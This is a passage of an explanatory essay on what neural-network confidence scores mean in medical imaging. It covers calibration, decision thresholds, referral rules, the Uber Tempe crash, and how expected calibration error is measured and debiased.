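# Uncertainty estimation for high-stakes use of deep networks: what it requires and where current methods fall short

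## What does a network's confidence score say?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers in that arithmetic, adjusting them over thousands of examples with known answers until the outputs come close to those answers. When the output is a choice among categories, such as "pneumonia" or "normal", the network is a classifier, and the category it picks is its label. Such programs are already used in medicine. The World Health Organization recommends three commercial products to read chest X-rays in place of human readers in tuberculosis screening, as Codlin, Vo and colleagues note in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* (2025).

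The software usually prints a confidence score, such as 0.95, beside the label. This number is sometimes the chance that the label is right, as people naturally assume, but nothing in how a network produces it guarantees that. Following one X-ray through the network is the easiest way to see why.

### One X-ray, from pixels to score

The X-ray enters the network as a grid of brightness values. In *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (2026), a comparison of chest X-ray models, each image is 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers. Early layers detect simple patterns in neighbouring pixels, such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The result is a list of numbers called features, each large when some pattern is present. For each possible label, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. The total, called a logit, can be any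 number, positive or negative, and has no units.

A function called softmax then turns the logits into shares. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$. Suppose the logits are 4 for pneumonia and 1 for normal. Then $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ is about 2.7, so the shares are 0.953 and 0.047. The confidence score is usually defined as the largest share, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), so the classifier labels the image "pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.953. *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* reproduces the display that a user of a two-label classifier sees, with a bar for each label and, for one sick child, 0.953 next to "Pneumonia".

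Many chest X-ray networks score each finding separately, because one patient can have several at once. The network in *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek et al., 2022) has 15 outputs and passes each logit through the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The 15 scores need not sum to one. If a finding has score $p$, the answer "present" has confidence $p$ and "absent" has confidence $1-p$.

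### Why shares that sum to one can still mislead

Softmax outputs sum to one because the formula divides by their total, so the sum is not evidence that they are accurate probabilities. Doubling both logits in the example, to 8 and 2, leaves the label the same but raises the score from 0.953 to 0.998. If the score were the probability that the label is correct, the chance of error would have fallen from about 5 in 100 to about 1 in 400 without any new information about the patient. The network would also give an X-ray of a knee two scores that sum to one, although neither "pneumonia" nor "normal lungs" applies to it.

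There is a reason to hope for better. The standard training penalty, as Guo and colleagues explain, is lowest on average only when the outputs equal the true probabilities. A real network has finite data and may not get there, and developers often change the penalty on purpose. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, studied a common change of this kind. Fewer than 2% of the X-rays in their data carried a pneumonia label, so developers of such classifiers make errors on the rare pneumonia cases count for more, with a weight of about 0.99 against 0.01. Caplin and colleagues trained networks on 112,120 X-rays with different weights, and the scores matched the observed pneumonia rates only when the two weights were equal. They also derived a correction for a score $a$ under weight $\beta$:

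$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,a}{\beta + (1-2\beta)\,a}$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a pneumonia rate of about 0.16. Someone who read the score as a probability would expect 5 false alarms in 100 cases with this score, but would get about 84.

Some software also rescales the network's score before displaying it. *Chester* (Cohen, Bertin and Frappier, 2019) describes a free X-ray tool that runs in a web browser. The tool stretches its outputs so that 50% falls at the cut-off with the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. If that cut-off were a raw output of 0.10, the tool would display 0.10 as 50% and 0.55 as 75%. This is a sensible way to mark a cut-off, but a displayed 50% does not mean that half of the patients with that score are ill.

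Commercial scores need the same caution. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, tested a Siemens Healthineers product that gives each finding a "confidence score" from 1 to 10. Two radiologists judged which findings were really present in 499 X-rays, using CT scans and other images where available. Among findings with the top score of 10, 80% of lung lesions, 64% of consolidations (lung tissue that has filled up and turned opaque) and 30% of pneumothoraces (air between the lung and the chest wall) were really present. The counts are small, and the pneumothorax figure rests on about ten alarms, but it seems unlikely that a score of 10 represents the same probability for all three findings.

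Another product, Lunit INSIGHT, gives a percentage that *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* describes as the probability that the image contains one of three findings. Codlin and colleagues ran two later versions of it on the same X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 10.3% of whom tested positive for tuberculosis. The median score was 0.35 in one version and 0.61 in the next. If either version's scores were probabilities of tuberculosis, they would average about 0.10, which is impossible when half of them are above 0.35. The score is for abnormality, which is broader than tuberculosis, but a clinic that kept its old cut-off with the new version would have sent 36% more people for testing. Sometimes users cannot compare scores with outcomes at all, as with the product in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary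 Error Patterns*, which was in routine use at a hospital but did not make scores of 50 or below available.

### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

People use "performs well" for three different properties. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The true error rate is the rest: the share of a defined group of cases that the classifier gets wrong. Discrimination is the ability to score people with the disease above people without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 are right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the label,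 $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the score:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A common summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between the two sides.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the answer is "pneumonia" whenever the pneumonia score exceeds 0.5, three very different predictors can all be 90% accurate.

One model ignores the X-rays and gives everyone a score of 0.10, which is the prevalence, the share of the group with the disease. It is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the people who get that score have pneumonia. But its AUROC is 0.5, and it misses all 100 people with pneumonia. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses this kind of predictor as a minimum baseline for real models.

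If a network gives every sick patient a disease probability of 0.02 and every healthy one 0.01, it ranks them perfectly and its AUROC is 1, but it labels every sick patient "normal" with a confidence of 0.98. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a real model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUROC at 0.91, but no woman then reaches the 10% risk at which doctors often recommend advanced surgery.

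The last predictor labels 90 of the 100 sick patients and 810 of the 900 healthy ones correctly, and gives every answer a score of 0.99. Its AUROC is a respectable 0.90, but a score of 0.99 implies about 10 errors in 1,000 answers, and the predictor makes 100. Lowering every score to 0.90 would make it calibrated by the definition above, but would still mislead a doctor who reads "pneumonia, 0.90". Only 90 of the 180 people it labels "pneumonia" have the disease, so those answers are right half the time, while its "normal" answers are right almost 99% of the time.

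### A probability for "this patient" is a frequency in a group

So 90%, 50% and 99% are all true of that predictor, each for a different group of answers. Any medical risk also depends on the group it is calculated for. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a model's estimate for one person is the probability of the event among people with the same values of the predictors. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the example of the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped her differently would have given her a different figure.

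In the Vietnamese data of Codlin and colleagues, 10.3% of everyone tested positive, 12.6% of men, 15.6% of people under 55, and 23.9% of men under 55 with no past tuberculosis. A 40-year-old man who has never had tuberculosis before belongs to all four groups, and all four figures are correct. Choosing among them is what philosophers call the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach's answer, which *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* discusses, was to use the narrowest group for which suitable statistics exist. That would favour 23.9%, but the group has only 197 people, and chance alone makes anything from about 18% to 30% plausible. Still narrower groups would eventually have too few people for useful statistics, and the narrowest would contain only the man himself, who either has the disease or does not.

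Calibration does not remove the difficulty. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) shows that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor one can put the patients it gets wrong into a group of their own. The default group for a confidence score is all the cases to which the network gives that score. Different networks group patients differently and can give the same patient very different scores. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the method, the definitions, the hospital and the training sample, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.93. Yet even with 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of estimates for a single patient spanned an average of 0.39 on a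 scale from 0 to 1.

Barreñada and colleagues do not conclude that doctors should drop such models, since a model can improve decisions across a population without determining anyone's "real" risk. This seems right, and it fits Höltgen's view that calibration is for predicting how many events will happen, not which ones.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Two women can have the same age, tumour size and blood results, yet one has a malignant tumour and the other a benign one. Even the best possible model using only those measurements would have to give both women the same confidence score. Uncertainty that remains because the input does not determine the label is called aleatoric. Collecting the same measurements from more patients will not reduce it, but a different test might.

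Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give the example of a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are the mirror image of the usual arrangement. A network trained to locate organs in MRI scans has little basis for locating this patient's organs if its training set contained no such patient, even if the scan is clear.

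Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses. A tutorial by CREATIS (2026), a medical-imaging laboratory in Lyon, advises further tests on the patient when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and distrust of the prediction when epistemic uncertainty is high. It also warns that the line between them can blur, since adding a new measurement may reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty. A single confidence score doesn't separate the two, or show how much the score would change if the model were trained on different data. Kompa and colleagues refitted a heart-disease model on 1,000 resampled datasets and followed two patients with estimated risks of 55% and 65%. The standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other.

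### Checking a score of 0.95

Developers check whether a score matches an observed frequency by counting outcomes in held-out data, which are labelled cases not used in training. They need separate cases because a network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new patients. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It* divides a public collection of 112,120 X-rays into 77,988 for training, 8,536 for choices made during development and 25,596 for the final test, with no patient in more than one part. Developers can also use held-out cases for recalibration, which adjusts a finished network's scores to fit observed frequencies without retraining it.

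The count holds for patients like those it included. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built on and those it is used on, such as patients from a second hospital, images from a new scanner, or cases from a season with more pneumonia. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, which uses data from the same population, from external validation, which uses data on people from another place, time or setting.

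Much of the practical interest in confidence scores comes from selective prediction, in which the software answers only when the score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. If the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.95, at most about 5 in 100 of its answers should be wrong. The predictor that assigns 0.99 to every case would refer none of them at this threshold, and all 100 errors would go through.

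A score of 0.95 should mean that 5 in 100 answers with that score are wrong. Checking this requires specifying the network, the patients and the label. It also takes more than 100 answers, because with a true error rate of 5%, chance alone can easily produce anywhere from 1 to 10 errors in 100.

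## Why do high-stakes decisions need an error probability for each case?

Whether 5 errors in 100 answers are acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. A missed case of bacterial pneumonia can kill, while an unneeded course of antibiotics usually means some expense and side effects. When two mistakes differ this much, it can be right to treat a patient who is probably healthy, and deciding when to do so requires the probability that the particular patient is ill.

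### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor must either treat a patient or not, and the patient has the disease with probability $p$. Treating a healthy person (a false positive) costs $C_{FP}$, leaving a sick person untreated (a false negative) costs $C_{FN}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of treating is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and the expected cost of not treating is $p\,C_{FN}$. Treating is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

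$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If acting on a wrong "healthy" does 19 times as much harm as acting on a wrong "sick", the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The doctor can act on "healthy" only if its chance of being wrong is below 5%, but can act on "sick" even if its chance of being wrong is 90%.

Suppose missing a sick patient does 19 units of harm and treating a healthy one does 1. A network gives a disease score of 0.02 to a group of patients, 10% of whom are sick. If the score were right, the expected harm per patient would be 0.02 × 19 = 0.38 without treatment and 0.98 with it, so the doctor leaves them untreated. At the true rate of 10%, the expected harm is 0.10 × 19 = 1.9 without treatment and 0.9 with it. Over 100 such patients, the wrong score adds 100 units of harm, even though the label "healthy" is right for 90 of them. A much larger error, such as a score of 0.60 when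 the true rate is 0.90, does no harm here because the doctor treats either way.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* describes their version, which compares the values of four outcomes: treated and sick ($U_1$), treated and healthy ($U_2$), untreated and sick ($U_3$), and untreated and healthy ($U_4$). The cost of a false negative is then $C_{FN} = U_1 - U_3$, and the cost of a false positive is $C_{FP} = U_4 - U_2$. So the 19 in the example stands for the harm that treatment would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the disease does. For a deadly disease with no useful treatment, $C_{FN}$ would be close to zero.

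In practice, the probability thresholds for acting range over most of the scale from 0 to 1. For example, *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

### Referral as a further option

Often the doctor or the software can also pass the case on, to a specialist or for another test. C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition by machine, worked out the best rule for this in papers of 1957 and 1970. In the simplest version every error costs 1 and every referral costs $c$. Giving the most probable label has an expected cost of $1 - \max_k p_k$, so referral is at least as cheap when

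$$\max_k p_k \le 1 - c$$

Chow's rule, as stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), is that software should answer only when its most probable label has a probability above $1 - c$, and otherwise refer the case. Here $c$ is the loss from a referral divided by the loss from an error. If a referral causes a fifth as much loss as an error, the software should answer only when that probability is above 0.8. With two labels, referral can be worthwhile only if $c$ is below 0.5, because the more probable label is wrong at most half the time.

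The same comparison works when the two errors have different costs. If referral costs $r$, it is better than not treating when $p > r/C_{FN}$, and better than treating when $p < 1 - r/C_{FP}$. With error costs of 1 and 19 and a referral cost of 0.5, the best policy is to leave patients untreated when $p$ is below about 0.026, treat them when it is above 0.5 and refer everyone in between. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives both thresholds and the highest referral cost at which referral is worthwhile, $C_{FP}C_{FN}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$. In this example, that maximum is 0.95, the expected cost of either action for a patient exactly at the treatment threshold. Hu's general formulas also allow referral to cost more for sick patients than for healthy ones, which is realistic when waiting is dangerous.

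Referral does not help patients with a score of 0.02 and a true rate of 0.10. Referring them would incur a loss of 0.5 each, less than either treating or not treating them, but the doctor sends them home because their score is below the referral threshold of 0.026. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

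Doctors already have a rule for choosing what to do based on the probability of disease. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 model with two cut-offs. The doctor rules the disease out if its probability is below the "test threshold", treats without further tests if it is above the "treatment threshold", and investigates if it is between the two.

### The medical argument

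Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov (2019), in *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making*, argued that medical AI needs a formal discipline for measuring uncertainty. Papers by Kompa and colleagues (2021) and by Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023, *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare*) followed. Together, the three papers argue from three premises: average accuracy does not show which patients are at risk of a wrong answer, some wrong answers do far more harm than others, and a person is available to take the doubtful cases.

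Suppose two networks are each 95% accurate, getting about 50 of 1,000 patients wrong. The first has the same 5% chance of error for every patient. The second makes 40 of its errors on 100 patients with poor images and 10 on the other 900. A doctor who rechecks the 100 poor images can catch most of the second network's errors, but no such group exists for the first. An error probability for each case is therefore useful to the extent that risk varies between cases and the estimate tracks that variation. There is good reason to think risk does vary. In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, a review of 30 studies, Loftus, Shickel and colleagues note that networks with good typical performance make "rare but egregious errors". Clinicians also ask about single cases. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes how radiologists, shown a model for rare tumours of the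 thymus built on ten years of their hospital's scans, wanted to know how sure they could be about its prediction for a new patient.

Chua and colleagues separate uses that can tolerate some errors from uses that require "zero tolerance" of false negatives, false positives or both. Taken literally, zero tolerance of false negatives makes $C_{FN}$ infinite and the treatment threshold zero, so the software could never send home anyone with any chance of disease. A test also could not confirm that the goal had been met, because even 1,000 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of about 3 in 1,000. It seems better to read "zero" as a very low rate that someone has to specify.

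The premise about people relies on an analogy with medical practice. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Research Spotlight* (2023), which summarizes the work by Chua and colleagues, compares the software to a junior physician, who is expected to consult a senior colleague about a difficult case. Kompa and colleagues similarly call seeking a second opinion a natural reflex for doctors.

But some of the most attractive uses of medical AI are in places with nobody to consult. In an interview with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Begoli imagined portable MRI scanners diagnosing cancer in remote areas that have no radiologists or oncologists. Referral there might mean a journey of several days, making it too burdensome to be worthwhile. The decision whether to treat would still depend on $p$. A shortage of doctors therefore weakens the case for software that abstains, but makes accurate probabilities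 more important.

### How strong is "necessary"?

Kompa and colleagues call the ability to express uncertainty a "necessary capability" for safe clinical use, and they want a warning about the individual patient. Begoli, in the Oak Ridge interview, calls certification by uncertainty quantification a "necessary step". Begoli's example to follow is the US nuclear weapons programme, in which computer simulations have replaced physical tests and scientists measure how far to trust the simulations. This kind of certification mainly checks a whole system, including how sensitive it is to particular datasets. A device that only answers yes or no could pass such a check, however thorough, without ever warning about an individual patient.

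Choosing the best action does not strictly require an exact probability, even when one option is to refer the case to a person. The choice depends only on which side of each threshold the probability $p$ of a positive label falls. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to build a classifier that refers cases without estimating probabilities. For two labels and a referral cost of 0.2, they train one classifier to decide whether $p$ is above 0.8 and another to decide whether it is above 0.2. The system labels the case positive if both answers are yes, labels it negative if both are no, and refers it if they disagree.

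Training software for one treatment threshold builds in a fixed judgment of how harmful each kind of error is, but in medicine those harms vary from patient to patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that the threshold depends on how ill the patient is and on how the clinician and the patient weigh the risks, and that there is no agreed method for setting it. Software that gives a trustworthy probability can be used with any of these thresholds, whereas software trained for one threshold suits only patients for whom errors would be similarly harmful.

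A fixed cut-off may be enough, in which case the score need not be a probability. A developer can choose the cut-off and measure its sensitivity (the share of sick people it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects Chow's rule with a method that sets referral cut-offs from the ROC curve, which plots true positives against false positives.

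If the predictor from the previous section has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, only 1.2% of its "normal" answers are wrong at the 10% prevalence used there. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 0.05 does well by following the labels. But if 40% of patients have pneumonia, 6.9% of the "normal" answers are wrong, which is over the threshold. Even at 10% prevalence, following the labels fails if the patient is frail and the costs are 1 and 99, because the threshold is then 0.01 and the 1.2% error rate exceeds it. The objection therefore holds for screening programmes with a stable population, one set of costs and a cut-off chosen to match them, but not for a general hospital tool that many departments use for different decisions.

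**Many devices give only a yes or no.** IDx-DR, a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that US regulators authorised in 2018, gives one of two results for a usable photograph, which are to see an eye specialist or to be screened again in 12 months. This is reasonable because only two actions are available, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary appointment, and the next screening can catch some of the misses. Such devices show that software can be useful without an error probability for each case, which counts against the claim that one is strictly necessary.

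A yes or no is less useful than a probability to a doctor who has other evidence to combine with it, such as symptoms and blood tests. With only a yes, the doctor has to give a result just over the cut-off the same weight as one far above it.

**Doctors rarely state calibrated probabilities either.** *How do physicians decide to treat* observes that doctors often judge both the likelihood of disease and the balance of benefit and harm intuitively. This is a good reason not to demand more of software that only advises, because a doctor who finds its answer odd can examine the patient again or ask a colleague. It is a much weaker reason when software acts alone, because the software has no such check unless someone builds one in, and one faulty cut-off can affect every patient at every site. Medicine is also moving towards explicit numbers for some common conditions, with scoring rules such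 as the Wells score for blood clots in the leg.

Software can need an error probability that nobody yet knows how to supply. Begoli considers the lack of theory the hardest obstacle, and Loftus and colleagues found no consensus on the best method.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the output of the car's perception system, which combined cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement). The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

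| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
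| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The changes of label made the software's predictions much worse. The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a likely goal, such as driving along a lane, which it assigned based on the label. Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using its earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software predicted her path without the evidence of her earlier movement.

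A system that kept several labels open, with a probability for each, would not have needed to discard the pedestrian's track when the leading label changed. It could also have slowed down because the labels were unstable. Based on the NTSB's figures, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the label became "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, and it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber replayed the sensor data through a later version, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained other changes too, so the replay does not show how much the tracking fix contributed.

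Braking at every doubtful object is also risky. In 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact.

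A confidence score beside each label would have changed none of these rules. The software already labeled unknown objects "other", and it assumed they were standing still. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could project a path from their observed speed if the label stayed the same. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system during self-driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

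Uber's last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. The operator was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and the car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

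## How is the gap between confidence and error measured?

If a network gave thousands of patients a score of exactly 0.95, we could check that score by counting outcomes. Weather forecasters were once in a similar position, because their forecasts often repeated the same values. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) recounts that the earliest work on calibration covered only forecasts with a finite set of values. A neural network can give every patient a different score, so comparing scores with outcomes requires grouping similar scores, and the measured gap depends on the grouping.

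### A reliability diagram from 100 answers

Suppose a network labels each of 100 X-rays "pneumonia" or "normal". With two labels, its confidence in the label it chooses can range from 0.5 to 1, and a developer divides that range into three bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 too low |
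| 0.67 to 0.83 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 too high |
| 0.83 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 too high |

A reliability diagram plots the average confidence in each bin on the horizontal axis against the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Here the point for the lowest bin lies above the diagonal, because the network was underconfident there, and the other two lie below it. The ECE turns the diagram into one number by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

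$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

For these answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.09, an average gap of 9 percentage points. Many medical imaging researchers have skipped this check. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies from 2016 to 2021, and its table lists a reliability diagram or some form of ECE for only six.

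### Why the answer depends on the bins

The ECE depends on how the developer bins the answers, even when the network and its answers stay the same. Putting all 100 answers in one bin gives an average confidence of 0.82 and 77 right answers, so the ECE falls to 0.05. If the developer instead splits the original top bin at 0.95, with 24 of 25 answers right at an average confidence of 0.92 and 18 of 25 right at 0.98, the ECE is 0.11.

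Coarse bins give lower error figures because gaps in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. In their worst case, the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested a recalibrated network on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

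With limited data, chance raises the ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated network will get a few more or a few fewer answers right in each bin than its scores imply, and the ECE counts both as error because it ignores the direction of a gap. With the bins and average scores in the table, a perfectly calibrated network would have an average ECE of about 0.05 in samples of 100 and about 0.005 in samples of 10,000. So an ECE of 0.05 from 100 patients is not evidence of miscalibration.

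Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated networks whose true calibration error they knew and found that the standard ECE could be too high or too low. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the bias and found the number of bins that minimises it. Even with that number of bins, the guaranteed accuracy of the estimate improves only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the possible error takes about eight times as many cases. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, obtain the same rate.

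The type of bin matters too. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that modern networks tend to be confident, so equal-width bins put most answers in the last few and leave the others nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that each hold the same number of answers. They also proposed a version of the ECE that uses as many of these bins as possible while the share of right answers still rises from one bin to the next. They used both the standard ECE and the new version to pick one of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The standard ECE's choice matched their most careful estimate of the best method for three classifiers, and the new version's choice matched it for seven.

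### Removing the bias and adding error bars

The source of the upward bias is easiest to see with squared gaps. Each answer's error is 1 minus its confidence if it is right, and 0 minus its confidence if it is wrong. Squaring a bin's average error multiplies each answer's error by itself and by every other answer's error. If the network is calibrated, the products of different answers' errors average zero, but the squared errors are never negative, so they bias the result upward. A debiased estimator leaves out these squared errors. For the 100 answers above, if each is assigned its bin's average confidence, this lowers the root-mean-square gap from 0.094 to 0.055. The remaining gap comes entirely from the top bin.

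Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort the answers by score, multiply each answer's error by its neighbour's, and average the products. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls only slightly short unless calibration varies sharply between nearby scores. No method can rule out such variation without assumptions, because scores could alternate between too high and too low faster than any finite sample would reveal. Chatterjee and Barber consider it mild to assume that standard classifiers don't vary this way, which seems fair, but the need for an assumption means that a low ECE never proves calibration by itself.

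Another fault of the ECE is that a tiny change in the scores can change it greatly, which smoother measures address. Suppose half of a group is ill and a network gives everyone a disease score of 0.500, which is perfectly calibrated. If the network now gives 0.501 to the ill and 0.499 to the healthy, the exact calibration error jumps to about 0.5, because everyone with a score of 0.501 is ill and no one with a score of 0.499 is. Chatterjee and Barber describe one alternative, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, which is at most 0.001 in this example. However, when Roelofs and colleagues tested an estimator that replaces bins with a smooth curve, it was much more biased than the binned versions on realistic scores.

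An ECE also needs an error bar, which usually comes from the bootstrap, a method that recalculates the ECE on many random resamples of the same data. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found in simulations with 100 cases that bootstrap intervals missed the true ECE too often when that ECE was small. One likely reason is that a resample contains some cases twice, which brings back the self-products. Their intervals instead use the mathematical distribution of the debiased estimator, which has a different form for calibrated and miscalibrated models.

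The two methods disagreed about a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data. Its estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, but the interval from Sun and colleagues' method ran from 0 to 8.3%. Given the second interval, developers could fairly say that the test found no miscalibration, although an error of 8% would also fit the data. Small test sets often leave this much uncertainty. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

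### Scores that reward the true probability

Even a perfect estimate of the ECE would give the best possible score, zero, to a model that assigns every patient a probability equal to the disease's prevalence, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. Two older measures avoid this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of disease and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Log loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both.

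Both are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a patient's true risk is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. The plain absolute difference is not proper. For a patient with a 10% risk, stating 0 gives an expected absolute error of 0.10, and stating the truth gives 0.18, so the measure would reward a model for false certainty.

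Log loss is also lowest at $q = p$, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If a model predicts a risk of 0.02 for patients whose true risk is 0.10, its expected Brier score is 7% higher than with the correct prediction, and its expected log loss is 26% higher. Log loss therefore suits decisions in which wrongly calling a patient healthy is dangerous. However, the average log loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one patient's actual outcome.

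The Brier score splits into three parts. Group the patients by score, and let group $k$ have score $f_k$, a share $w_k$ of all patients and a share $\bar{y}_k$ who are ill, with $\bar{y}$ the share ill overall. Within a group, the average squared error is $(f_k - \bar{y}_k)^2$ plus the variance of the outcomes, $\bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)$. Averaged over the groups, those variances equal the overall variance minus the variance between groups, which gives

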